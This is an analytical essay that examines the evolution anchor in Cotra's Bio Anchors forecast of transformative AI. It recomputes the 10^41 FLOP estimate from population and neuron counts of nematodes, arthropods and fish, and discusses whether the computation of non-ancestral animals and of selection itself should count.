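# Why insects and nematodes dominate the evolution anchor's compute estimate in Bio Anchors

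## How the evolution anchor reaches 10^41 operations

Bio Anchors is a forecast of when developers will be able to afford the computation needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra (2020) presented it in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a four-part draft for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Nobody had trained such a system, so she could not directly measure the computation required. Instead, she estimated how much computation went into producing the human brain, a working example of general intelligence.

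A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. Amounts of computation are given in FLOP, and rates in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The numbers below are so large that they are usually best compared in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in computing, divides the forecast into two questions: how much computation training would take with 2020 algorithms, and when a developer could pay for that much, given cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets. Cotra gave six answers to the first question. Each starts from a biological quantity, which she calls a biological anchor.

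| Anchor | Starting point | Median training cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one human brain from infancy to about age 32 | 10^28 FLOP |
| Neural network, short horizon | The brain's FLOP/s, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10^31 FLOP |
| Genome | The brain's FLOP/s, with as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 FLOP |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The brain's FLOP/s, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 FLOP |
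| Neural network, long horizon | The brain's FLOP/s, with feedback after months or years | 10^38 FLOP |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 FLOP |

"Horizon" here means how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well.

The evolution anchor is the largest of the six. It assumes that human-designed architectures and training methods are only about as efficient as natural selection. Finding a transformative model would then take about as much compute as simulating natural selection from a very primitive start, such as a randomly connected nerve net of a few dozen cells. Because evolution produced human intelligence, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) treats the total as a soft upper bound on what engineers should need. Cotra gave the anchor a weight of only 10% in her forecast,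 whose median date was about 2050. By 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, that date no longer looked plausible, chiefly because algorithms had improved much faster than she assumed.

### The nematode sum

Cotra multiplies the time since neurons first appeared by the rate at which all animal brains together were computing at a typical moment in that time. To estimate the rate, she uses a nematode as the typical animal. Nematodes are roundworms, most of them microscopic. The best-studied species, *C. elegans*, has 302 neurons joined by about 7,500 synapses, the connections through which one neuron signals to another.

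Bio Anchors estimates that a nematode's brain performs roughly 10,000 FLOP/s and cites its synapse count in a footnote. The footnote doesn't explain how to convert synapses to operations, but Cotra explained the conversion for the human brain in an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*. A synapse performs one to ten operations each time it fires, and it fires about once a second. Her central estimate is therefore about one FLOP per synapse per second, which gives 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain. The same rule gives 7,500 FLOP/s for the nematode, which rounds to 10^4.

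For the population she went to a table of wild-animal numbers in Reducing Suffering's *How many wild animals are there*, whose author calls the figures "amateur estimates". The table puts nematodes at 10^20 to 10^22 individuals alive at any time, and Cotra takes the middle. The whole calculation is then short:

10^4 FLOP/s per worm × 10^21 worms = 10^25 FLOP/s

10^25 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

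Cotra uses nematodes, even though a human brain does a hundred billion times as much computation as a worm's, because she compares totals across populations. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each come to 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, which is 70% of the nematode total. The two totals are close enough today that the uncertainty in the worm count could reverse their order. With 10^20 nematodes, the human total would be seven times the nematode total.

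Humans account for a much smaller share of the computation over evolutionary time than they do today, because large human populations are so recent. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, put the number of people before agriculture at under 10^7. At Cotra's rate, those people performed less than 10^22 FLOP/s, a thousandth of what she attributes to nematodes. Even the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived, at 10^24 FLOP each (Cotra's figure for a brain's first 32 years), total only 10^35 FLOP, or one millionth of the evolution anchor. Cotra thinks it likely that populations of animals with tiny nervous systems stayed about the same throughout, so she extends the present nematode count back to the first neurons. She concludes that the "average ancestor" was tiny and computed about as much as a nematode. She uses "ancestor" loosely, since most of the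 worms she counts were not ancestors of humans.

Insects do not appear in this derivation. Cotra writes of "animals with very few neurons", gives nematodes as her example, and remarks that the 10^25 leaves out other animals with similar or smaller nervous systems. Astral Codex Ten describes the anchor as treating every animal except nematodes as a rounding error. As a description of the multiplication that is fair, though 7 × 10^24 against 10^25 is hardly a rounding error, and Cotra sets humans aside because they came late. (The same article gives the anchor as 10^45 FLOP, which is four orders of magnitude too high.)

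Cotra gives inconsistent figures for the length of evolution. She dates the first nervous systems to about 6 × 10^8 years ago, refers to "~1 billion years" of evolution a few lines later, and said 1.2 billion in the interview with Filan. Those durations are 1.9, 3.2 and 3.8 × 10^16 seconds, but she uses 10^16 seconds, which is about 320 million years. Ahuja and Schmidt repeat the mismatch when they restate her inputs, equating 10^9 years with 10^16 seconds. Using the three durations she mentions would give totals between 2 and 4 × 10^41 FLOP.

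Cotra also changes the collective rate. She derives 10^25 FLOP/s but later uses 3 × 10^24 when she compares evolution with AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft and took about 10^23 FLOP to train. She does not explain the lower number, but 10^41 FLOP divided by the seconds in a billion years is 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP/s, so she may have worked backwards from the total. Her point that training AlphaStar took less compute than one second of evolution holds at either rate.

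None of these slips changes the total by as much as one order of magnitude. They are consistent with Cotra's own account of the work, in which she calls this hypothesis "the one I have spent the least time thinking about" and expects that more research could easily improve the inputs. Critics have mostly not challenged those inputs. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quoted the derivation in full and found the rough parity between small-brained and large-brained animals plausible at first sight, though he said he had not looked at the literature. His objection concerned the compute needed to simulate the environment in which the animals lived. Ahuja and Schmidt's list of the main criticisms of the anchor contained no challenge to the animal counts.

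### From a single number to a distribution

Cotra used 10^41 as the centre of a probability distribution. She started with the uncertainty about how long the period was, how much a nematode's nervous system computes, and how many ancestors were alive on average. She then added an adjustment, also used in her other anchors, for how much better or worse machine-learning architectures might be than brains.

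Cotra then multiplied the result by a second distribution, a skewed log-normal, whose logarithm follows a lopsided bell curve. Its median is zero orders of magnitude (multiplication by one), so the centre stays near 10^41. Its standard deviation is about five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000. It is skewed to the left, so the probability falls more slowly toward smaller amounts of training computation. Cotra thinks that as much computation as evolution used would be enough, and that there is a substantial chance of needing far less.

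That second stage makes the distribution very wide regardless of the animal counts. On a logarithmic scale, the variances of independent inputs add, so an input with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude would increase a standard deviation of five orders to only about 5.4.

Cotra moved the centre of the lifetime anchor up by three orders of magnitude because she thought human engineers do worse than a child's brain at learning. She could have used similar reasoning to move the evolution anchor down, since she believed there were fairly straightforward ways to improve on evolution, such as smaller populations and less noisy tests of fitness. She left its centre unchanged, partly to keep the report simple. She also thought the count might be too low, because it omits the precursors of true neurons, and because simulating the DNA of early animals with only a few neurons might take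 more computation than simulating their nervous systems. Correcting for this would have taken time, and she describes leaving the centre alone as "an easy fudge" to make up for it.

Cotra also avoided a larger downward shift because the long-horizon neural network anchor has its median at 10^38 FLOP, only three orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor's. Putting the evolution anchor lower than that seemed strange to her, because the evolution hypothesis is supposed to describe a world in which our training methods work less well than stochastic gradient descent, the standard technique of improving a network through many small corrections. Finally, she expected some machine-learning researchers to argue that training would need substantially more computation than evolution used. She disagreed, but wanted the distribution to give that view real weight.

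Bio Anchors uses 10^41 operations both as an estimate of the computation animal brains performed over evolution and as the median compute training would need if the evolution hypothesis were true. The nematode estimate supports only the first use. The second also depends on the decision to leave the median at the estimate for animal brains, and the arguments for that decision are mostly about simplicity and keeping the six anchors in a sensible order.

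### The earlier sum with insects

The idea of including insects comes from Shulman and Bostrom, who made a similar calculation eight years earlier to see whether computers would soon be fast enough to evolve intelligence by simulated natural selection. They argued that most of the computation in such a simulation would go into testing each creature's fitness. Since this plausibly means simulating its brain as it develops and learns, they counted neurons rather than animals.

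The estimate starts with 10^19 insects and assigns each one 10^5 neurons, the number in a fruit fly, for a total of 10^24. The figure per insect is deliberately high. A honeybee has just under a million neurons and an ant about 250,000, but most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. The estimate then adds an order of magnitude for copepods (small aquatic crustaceans), birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals, which brings the total to 10^25. Humans before agriculture had fewer than 10^18 neurons between them, a negligible share. Because of the allowance for other animals, insects account for only a tenth of the final figure. The other nine tenths are a round allowance rather than a count, so the estimate doesn't show that insects dominate, even though it is built on them.

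A billion years of 10^25 neurons is 10^34 neuron-years, where a neuron-year is one neuron working for one year. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that a computer would need between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s to run all of this in one year. To compare that rate with Cotra's total, we multiply it by the roughly 3.2 × 10^7 seconds in a year, which gives between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP.

Nearly all of this range comes from disagreement about how much detail a simulated neuron needs. The table covers the neuron models that the paper lists, with figures rounded to powers of ten. The first row shows the stated lower end for comparison.

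| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed for a one-year run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None given (implied by the stated lower end) | 0.001 | 10^31 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^38 FLOP |
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons, at its cheapest | 1 | 10^34 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^41 FLOP |
| Extremely simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^44 FLOP |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, electrically realistic | 10^6 | 10^40 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^47 FLOP |
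| Multicompartmental model, at its most expensive | 10^10 | 10^44 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^51 FLOP |

The upper end of the range follows from the paper's inputs, but the lower end, 10^31 FLOP/s, does not. Shulman and Bostrom put an extremely simple neuron at 1,000 FLOP/s and allow that more abstract models could reduce this by two or three orders of magnitude, which leaves at least 1 FLOP/s. A total of 10^31 would allow only 0.001 FLOP/s per neuron, or one arithmetic step every 17 minutes. The published figure could come from subtracting the three orders of magnitude twice, or from using 10^22 neurons, about a thousand per insect, although the sentence that gives the range specifies 10^25. The paper's inputs give a lower end of 10^34 FLOP/s, or 3 × 10^41 FLOP in total.

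With that correction, the lowest-compute version of the insect sum almost equals Cotra's number, and the two would be identical if she had used a full billion years. This match doesn't confirm the estimate, because it arises from two differences that happen to cancel. Cotra's 10^21 nematodes have 3 × 10^23 neurons, each performing about 33 FLOP/s. Shulman and Bostrom assume about 33 times as many neurons, and in the lowest-compute case each performs a thirty-third as much computation. With the next model up, the extremely simple single neuron, the insect-based total is a thousand times larger.

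## Which animals carry most of the world's neural computation

Cotra's calculation uses a figure of 10^21 nematodes, and Shulman and Bostrom's uses 10^19 insects. Ecologists have since published better counts of both groups. They have also counted marine animals, which neither calculation lists separately.

### How many small animals there are

Cotra's nematode range comes from Reducing Suffering, where the author multiplied densities of 10^5 to 10^8 worms per square metre by about 10^14 square metres of productive land, then assumed that the sea holds a comparable number. Van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues (*Soil nematode abundance and functional group composition at a global scale*, 2019) compiled microscope counts from 6,759 soil samples, trained a model to predict density from 73 maps of climate, soil and vegetation, and added up its predictions for the world's land. They estimated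 a total of (4.4 ± 0.64) × 10^20 nematodes.

The real uncertainty is probably wider than that margin. The model explained only 43% of the variation in data held back from its training, although local errors partly average out over the globe. The count also stops 15 cm down, and extraction recovers fewer than half the worms in some samples. Geisen has guessed that the top 15 cm hold 90% of soil nematodes, which would raise the total to 4.9 × 10^20. Georgia Ray's *How many neurons are there?* (Eukaryote Writes Blog, 2018) calculates that another 9 × 10^19 small animals, mostly nematodes, live on the ocean floor. The soil and ocean-floor figures add up to about 6 × 10^20. Cotra's 10^21 is less than twice that, and missed worms could account for the difference.

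Many estimates of the world's insect population probably derive from a 1960 calculation by the entomologist C. B. Williams, which Reducing Suffering quotes. Researchers at Rothamsted, an experimental station in south-east England, had extracted 200 to 400 million insects per acre from the top few inches of soil, or five to ten per square centimetre. Williams multiplied this by the world's land area and got about 8 × 10^18. He thought that might be too high, because cold regions such as Greenland must have fewer insects, so he chose 10^18 as a working hypothesis, with a range of 10^17 to 10^19.

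Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, collected about 7,000 measurements from some 500 sites and multiplied each biome's average density by its area. They estimated that there are 10^19 soil arthropods, with an uncertainty of a factor of two in either direction. They warn that field workers tend to sample in rich countries and in seasons when the animals are plentiful. Arthropods above ground add little to the total.

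Shulman and Bostrom therefore had about the right number of animals, but most of them are not insects. About 95% are mites, which are arachnids, and springtails, which are tiny wingless relatives of insects. *Globally invariant metabolism but density-diversity mismatch in springtails* gives an independent estimate of 2 × 10^18 springtails, close to Rosenberg and colleagues' 3 × 10^18. Ants, termites, beetles and all other larger soil arthropods number only about 5 × 10^17.

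*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that the sea contains 10^20 arthropods and 10^15 fish, each rounded to the nearest power of ten. Milo Lab's *Estimating the biomass of marine arthropods* derives the arthropod figure by dividing 0.56 billion tonnes of carbon, mostly in copepods, by 4 micrograms of carbon per animal. Measured copepods range from 0.15 to 100 micrograms, and the 4 is the geometric mean of those extremes. Using the extremes instead would give between 6 × 10^18 and 4 × 10^21 animals. Ray's count, from net samples, is 8 × 10^18.

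Small animals far outnumber larger ones, with several hundred thousand nematodes for every fish. Whether they also do most of the neural computation depends on how much each animal's nervous system does.

### Counting neurons

Ray estimated how many neurons are alive today for Paul Christiano, who later advised on Cotra's report. For each group of animals, she multiplied the neuron count of a representative species or type by the group's population. She used the 302 neurons of *C. elegans* for all nematodes because its length, about 1 mm, is roughly average for them. She used the fruit fly's 100,000 to 200,000 neurons for larger insects, which she took to be 1% to 5% of land arthropods. She used springtails for the remaining arthropods. Nobody had formally counted a springtail's neurons, so she scaled down the fruit fly's count by body size to get 5,800.

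Her fish estimate starts from an acoustic survey that found 10^10 tonnes of fish in the oceans. She attributed about a tenth of this to the species that people catch. For an upper bound, she assumed that every other fish is the size of a bristlemouth, a deep-water fish weighing a third of a gram, and has 5 million neurons, as a zebrafish does. That comes to 2.8 × 10^16 fish. For a lower bound, she assumed that the uncaught species have the same mix of sizes as the catch, which contains more large fish and so fewer neurons per tonne.

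Ray's summary gives 1.2 to 7.7 × 10^23 neurons for nematodes, 1 to 2 × 10^23 for land arthropods and 0.4 to 1.4 × 10^23 for fish. The total is between 3 × 10^23 and 10^24, spread fairly evenly among the three groups unless the nematode count is near its upper end. The longer version of the article gives a higher total, 1 to 3 × 10^24, which appears to contain an error. Its upper figure for nematodes, 2.73 × 10^24 neurons, is exactly 100 times the number that the ocean-floor nematodes in her estimate would have at 302 neurons each.

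Grilo (2025), in *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations*, repeated the estimate with the newer head counts to compare welfare across species. He found 1.2 × 10^23 neurons in soil nematodes, 6 × 10^22 in soil arthropods and 10^22 in wild fish. Nematodes have nearly two-thirds of the neurons in his table. His total for fish is far below Ray's upper bound because he uses Bar-On and colleagues' estimate of 10^15 fish, although he assumes 10 million neurons per fish, twice Ray's figure.

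Some of Grilo's inputs are weak. His neuron counts for springtails (6,000), mites (2,750) and the typical soil nematode (240) are guesses from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model. The springtail figure is close to Ray's, but this adds little support because the model may have used the same body-size comparison. Grilo also leaves out marine arthropods, ocean-floor nematodes and all the larger soil arthropods except ants and termites. Even so, nematodes rank first or close to first on both measures.

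### From neurons to operations

Cotra's method attributes computation to synapses, and the number of synapses per neuron varies greatly between animals. *C. elegans* has about 25 per neuron. The FlyWire consortium's 2024 map of an adult fruit fly's brain contains about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, or about 360 per neuron. A human brain has 86 billion neurons and, by the range Cotra cites, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, or about 1,200 to 12,000 per neuron.

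Seven billion humans have 6 × 10^20 neurons, only 0.2% as many as the nematodes in Cotra's estimate, but she assigns them 70% as many FLOP/s. That works out to about 12,000 FLOP/s per human neuron and 33 per nematode neuron, a ratio of about 350 to 1.

Part of that ratio comes from using the top of the range for the number of human synapses. If a human brain has 10^14 synapses, then 10^15 FLOP/s means ten operations per synapse per second. The same rate would give each worm 75,000 FLOP/s, and the human total would fall to about 9% of the nematode total.

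The table below uses one FLOP per synapse per second for every group. The assumed number of synapses per neuron is 25 (as in the worm) to 360 (as in the fly) for springtails, mites and copepods, and 360 to 1,000 for fish. The upper fish figure is slightly below the lowest human figure.

| Animals | Population | Neurons each | Synapses each | All neurons | Total FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nematodes, Cotra's count | 10^21 | 302 | 7,500 | 3 × 10^23 | 7.5 × 10^24 |
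| Nematodes, newer counts | 6 × 10^20 | 302 | 7,500 | 1.8 × 10^23 | 4.5 × 10^24 |
| Land arthropods, if all had fly brains | 10^18 to 10^19 | 140,000 | 5 × 10^7 | 1.4 × 10^23 to 1.4 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 |
| Springtails and mites | 9.5 × 10^18 | 3,800 | 95,000 to 1.4 million | 3.6 × 10^22 | 9 × 10^23 to 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Larger soil arthropods | 5 × 10^17 | 140,000 | 5 × 10^7 | 7 × 10^22 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
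| Copepods and similar | 10^20 | 700 | 17,500 to 250,000 | 7 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^24 to 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Fish, Bar-On and colleagues' count | 10^15 | 10^7 | 3.6 × 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^22 | 4 × 10^24 to 10^25 |
| Fish, Ray's upper count | 2.8 × 10^16 | 5 × 10^6 | 1.8 × 10^9 to 5 × 10^9 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26 |
| Humans | 7 × 10^9 | 8.6 × 10^10 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 6 × 10^20 | 7 × 10^23 to 7 × 10^24 |

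If every land arthropod had a fruit fly's brain, as Shulman and Bostrom in effect assumed, together they would do 7 to 70 times as much computation as Cotra's nematodes. For 10^19 arthropods, accounting for the actual mix of animals lowers the estimate from 5 × 10^26 to about 3 or 4 × 10^25 FLOP/s. Most of that comes from the 5% that are neither springtails nor mites.

Assuming that each of those larger arthropods has a fly's brain may still overestimate their computation, since some could be larvae or very small species. A more cautious estimate includes only the ants and termites, for which Grilo uses 250,000 and 100,000 neurons. At the fly's ratio of synapses to neurons, they perform about 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s, roughly as much as all of Cotra's nematodes. So insects probably do at least as much computation as nematodes despite having fewer neurons, if synapses are the right thing to count.

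Copepods might also rival the nematodes, though the evidence is weak. Their neuron count comes from a personal communication reporting 400 neurons in a copepod larva, which Ray scaled by body length to 728 for an adult. She treated copepods as a minor group, but her estimate of their population was about a twelfth of the one from Bar-On and colleagues.

The estimate for fish is the most uncertain in the table. Cotra compares nematodes with humans and never mentions fish, yet the lowest fish estimate is close to the newer nematode total and the highest is about thirty times as large. Nearly all of this spread comes from the unknown size of the average fish and the assumed number of synapses per neuron. If both are near their upper ends, most of the world's neural computation happens in small fish with millions of neurons.

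Adding up one row for each group gives between 4 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP/s for the world today, or 4 to 20 times the rate Cotra used. Nematodes supply at most a fifth of this total, or up to a third if ants and termites are the only larger arthropods counted. The broader claim about small animals is better supported. All the animals in the table except humans and fish are very small, and together they contribute the most computation unless the fish estimate is near the top of its range.

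### Is 10,000 FLOP/s right for a worm?

Cotra took her human figure from a companion study, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several estimation methods. He found 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, with a best guess of about 10^15, and thought it less than 10% likely that the task needs more than 10^21. He was estimating how much computation would be enough to match the brain's performance with the right software, rather than how many operations a brain carries out.

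Applying the same spread of two orders of magnitude each way to the worm gives 10^2 to 10^6 FLOP/s. An error that affects all synapses equally would change the world total but not which animals lead. For example, reproducing how synapses learn, as well as how they pass signals, might take 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, which would raise every total in the table a thousandfold.

An error specific to worms could change the ranking. The rule of one operation per synapse per second assumes that neurons fire about once a second, but most *C. elegans* neurons signal through graded changes in voltage instead of discrete spikes, so a firing rate does not describe them well. A simulation that updated each of the worm's 7,500 synapses 100 times a second, at one operation per update, would need 750,000 FLOP/s. If only worms needed this higher update rate, Cotra's 10^21 nematodes would perform 7.5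 × 10^26 FLOP/s, more than every other group combined.

The neuron models in Shulman and Bostrom's list also suggest a figure higher than Cotra's 10^4 FLOP/s. With 302 neurons, a worm needs 3 × 10^5 FLOP/s under their extremely simple model and 3 × 10^8 under the electrically realistic Hodgkin-Huxley model. OpenWorm aims for that kind of physical realism and is trying to simulate the whole animal, which has about 1,000 cells. Its co-founder discusses the project's computing needs in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Stephen Larson*. A simulation of evolution would only need worms that behave appropriately, which should take much less computation. Carlsmith also found the arguments for lower estimates for the human brain stronger than those for higher ones. Cotra's figure is reasonable for a worm simulated in very little detail, but graded signalling makes it more likely to be too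 low than too high.

### Using today's animals for the past

Cotra gives no evidence for extending today's nematode count back to the first neurons, about 600 million years ago. Most of the animals in the table belong to groups, or live in habitats, that are younger than that. By the dates Ray uses, insects evolved about 470 million years ago, around the time plants colonised the land, and insect flight followed about 324 million years ago. More than four-fifths of today's nematodes live in soil, and only aquatic nematodes could have existed before there were soils with plants growing in them.

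These late starts would reduce each group's total by less than half. Suppose that for the first 130 million years the only nematodes were those on the ocean floor, at today's numbers, and that the modern soil population then appeared all at once. The nematode total over 600 million years would fall by less than a fifth. Starting the insect count at the origin of flight would remove a little under half of the insect total. Ray starts her count of fish 360 million years ago, when large predatory fish diversified, which would remove two-fifths of the fish total.

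It is harder to know how densely animals populated these habitats. Van den Hoogen and colleagues found that soil properties, including organic carbon, predict nematode numbers better than climate does. They also found that 39% of soil nematodes live in boreal forest and tundra, where cold slows decay and carbon builds up. In much warmer periods, when there was little boreal forest or tundra, there may have been far fewer nematodes, unless other soils supported more.

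Ray estimated the total over evolutionary history in two ways. First, she multiplied her lowest present-day total, 2.3 × 10^23 neurons, by the 470 million years since insects evolved, and got 10^32 neuron-years. Then she assumed that the number of neurons was proportional to the mass of plants and animals in a model of the past 540 million years, and got 7 × 10^32. The second figure implies an average of 1.3 × 10^24 neurons alive at once, which is above the present-day range in her summary but within the range in her longer version. The two results therefore differ more because of the number of neurons she assumes than because of the length of time.

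Cotra's inputs imply about 10^32 neuron-years, the same as Ray's lower figure. Shulman and Bostrom's 10^34 is 15 to 90 times Ray's estimates, because they assumed at least ten times as many neurons and counted them over a billion years. Cotra multiplies by about 320 million years, which is almost exactly the time since insects began to fly, so that period fits a total dominated by winged insects better than one dominated by nematodes.

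## Whether small animals' computation should count

The evolution anchor is meant to cover all animal brains, but in the calculation Cotra writes that "our ancestors were collectively performing" about 10^25 FLOP every second. Nematodes and insects, living and extinct, are distant cousins of humans, not ancestors. Humans could not have inherited any improvement in beetles' nervous systems over the past 200 million years.

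### A sum for human ancestors alone

At any moment in the past, the human lineage consisted of a single species, or a few populations that still interbred. A sum for the lineage should include every member of that species, since those that left no descendants also competed. Nobody knows how many there were, so the numbers below are illustrative assumptions.

Suppose that for 100 million years our ancestors were tiny animals, as numerous as the nematodes in Cotra's estimate and each computing as much as one nematode. Suppose that for the next 500 million years they were vertebrates, from early fish to primates, with 10^10 alive at a time and each computing at 10^10 FLOP/s. That is roughly the rate for a small fish at one operation per synapse per second.

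Tiny ancestors: 10^25 FLOP/s × 3.2 × 10^15 seconds = 3 × 10^40 FLOP

Vertebrate ancestors: 10^20 FLOP/s × 1.6 × 10^16 seconds = 1.6 × 10^36 FLOP

The tiny ancestors had a fifth as much time as the vertebrates but contribute about 20,000 times as much computation, entirely because there are 10^21 of them. That is almost certainly far too many individuals for one species. Cotra's nematode count covers a whole phylum, with many thousands of species. The next table reduces the number of tiny ancestors and keeps the vertebrates the same.

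| Tiny ancestors alive at once | Computation by tiny ancestors | Total for the lineage |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 3 × 10^40 FLOP | 3 × 10^40 FLOP |
| 10^19 | 3 × 10^38 FLOP | 3 × 10^38 FLOP |
| 10^17 | 3 × 10^36 FLOP | 5 × 10^36 FLOP |
| 10^15 | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 2 × 10^36 FLOP |

If 10,000 equally common species shared the 10^21 worms, each would have 10^17 members. A lineage of such species would give a total about 20,000 times smaller than the evolution anchor. If each tiny ancestral species had fewer than roughly 5 × 10^16 members, vertebrates would do most of the computing. Humans would also no longer be negligible, because the 10^35 FLOP performed by everyone who has ever lived would be about 6% of the vertebrate total.

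So the lineage-only total could be close to Cotra's estimate or more than four orders of magnitude below it, depending almost entirely on how common our ancestors were before they had backbones.

### Reasons to count every animal

An engineer rerunning evolution would not know at the start which small creatures would have large-brained descendants. The compute needed for the search therefore includes the lineages that never produced large brains. Counting only the lineage that did uses hindsight to exclude the rest.

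That is a good objection to the lineage-only sum, but it doesn't get us all the way back to 10^41. The engineer would not have to keep every failure running to the end. Nematodes still have very small nervous systems, while other groups have developed brains with millions or billions of neurons, and a rerun could give the stagnant lines less and less of the computer. Pruning has its own risk, because the human lineage also consisted of small, unpromising animals for a long time, and an impatient engineer might have deleted it. The sensible cost is probably somewhere between the two sums. (If our lineage also needed luck, even the full count could be too low, since we could only be looking back from a planet where the luck held.)

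Other species were also part of the environment in which our ancestors competed. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that species with no prospect of becoming generally intelligent, such as microorganisms, can still have a large influence on how intelligence develops. This is true, but it supports a different calculation from a count of brain computation, which leaves out microorganisms because they have no neurons and includes in full even nematodes that never affected a human ancestor. Simulated prey also only has to behave convincingly enough to be worth chasing. A stand-in that takes little compute might work as well as a complete nervous system, in which case its compute should be counted as part of the simulated environment.

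A third reason to count small animals is caution. The anchor is meant as an upper bound, so it should err on the high side, and including every animal is an easy way to ensure this. But Cotra also uses 10^41 as a median, and caution is a poor reason for choosing a median.

Ahuja and Schmidt also distinguish the computation evolution used to produce human intelligence from the computation people would need to produce it "in an evolution-flavoured way" with modern simulations. Counting every animal is a reasonable way to estimate the first amount, but the second depends on how much of evolution's computation helped to produce intelligence.

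### Selection for intelligence

Shulman and Bostrom think that only a small part of evolution's selection was for intelligence. The evolution of the molecules that supply cells with energy may account for a large share of all selection, and engineers can skip it by running their computers on electricity. Restricting the search to animals with nervous systems also excludes most organisms, since there are 4 to 6 × 10^30 bacteria and other prokaryotes alive today and only about 10^19 insects.

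Even among animals with brains, selection often works against greater intelligence, because more intelligent animals may need more energy or take longer to mature. Where most animals die young, the ability to learn has little time to make up for these disadvantages. A lot of selection also acts on parasites' ability to infect hosts and on hosts' immune defenses, which are unrelated to intelligence.

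Some of this apparently irrelevant selection may have laid necessary groundwork. Shulman and Bostrom cite the computer scientist Eric Baum, who argued that the organisation of the genome, some of which evolved before nervous systems, is valuable to an evolutionary search. An engineer starting with a random net of nerve cells would have to supply that groundwork or evolve it again. This argument supports adding computation from before the first neurons, but it gives little reason to count the nematodes that lived hundreds of millions of years afterwards.

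### Computation spent living and information gained by selection

A more basic problem with using brain activity to measure evolution's work is that running a nervous system for longer does not by itself add any selection. Two populations of worms could be equal in number and have identical nervous systems, but one might breed every week and the other once a year. Over a year their brains would perform the same number of operations, so they would contribute equally to Cotra's sum, but the first population would go through 52 rounds of selection and the second through one.

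Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons because testing fitness takes computation, but they think an adequate test could take far fewer operations than a brain performs over a natural lifespan. As a rough illustration, if a worm lives for 10^6 seconds (about twelve days) at 10^4 FLOP/s, it performs 10^10 FLOP in its life, and 10^41 FLOP is enough for 10^31 such lives. If 100 seconds of activity were enough to tell a better nervous system from a worse one, 10^31 tests would take only 10^37 FLOP.

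Population geneticists have tried to measure what selection achieves more directly, in bits of information. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, define this information as the difference between the populations that evolve under selection and those that would arise by chance. If selection determines which of the four DNA letters occupies one position in the genome, for example, that is worth two bits. They prove that

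information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

Here N is the size of the population and C measures how much fitness varies within it. C is zero if every animal has the same expected number of offspring. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents.

Their example uses a population of 10,000, with k = 2 and C = 0.03. The limit is then 600 bits per generation, or 6 × 10^8 bits in a million generations, which is a tenth of the most that a human genome could hold. They doubt that anything so fast happened in practice, because some selection was probably strong and therefore costly, and some may have undone earlier adaptation. Still, the amount of brain computation involved is strikingly small. If all 10,000 individuals had human brains and a generation lasted 20 years, they would perform about 6 × 10^33 FLOP in that time, less than a ten-millionth of the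 evolution anchor. (The 10,000 is an effective population size, a measure of how strongly chance affects a population, and the actual headcount would usually be higher.)

Earlier limits were much lower. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* puts the maximum for a mammalian gene pool at one bit per generation. The physicist David MacKay found that sexual reproduction allows a much faster rate, although he used a simple model in which the effects of genes on fitness add up. Hledík and colleagues' limit is more general, and exceeds the early ones by a factor of N, the population size, when selection on each gene is weak.

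None of these limits depends on how many operations a brain performs. Hledík and colleagues' limit does depend on the number of animals, N, which gives some support to counting large populations. But N is the size of one evolving population, so a billion extra nematodes can add information only to nematode genomes and not to ours.

Brain activity does matter indirectly, because an animal has to live for a while before its abilities can affect its survival. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* estimates that a human brain makes two updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one update in that time. Almost everything an animal learns this way is lost when it dies, except what it teaches others. Selection can still favour animals born ready to learn quickly, but a test of that ability has to last long enough for the animal to learn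 something. Short tests therefore look more promising for worms than for primates, and worms account for nearly all the computation in Cotra's estimate.

### How much an engineer could save

Cotra expects that engineers could do better than natural selection. She notes that food and space determine how many animals live in a habitat, and that nobody chose those numbers to evolve intelligence with little computation. She thinks the populations were probably far too large for that purpose.

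Halving a population halves the compute needed to simulate it, but also halves the maximum information it can gain, so a smaller population is not automatically more efficient. Simulating a population wastes compute when the population is too large to use its capacity to gain information. With 10^17 members and the other values from the example above, the limit would be 6 × 10^15 bits per generation, a million times what a human-sized genome can store. Cotra is very likely right about populations anywhere near that size.

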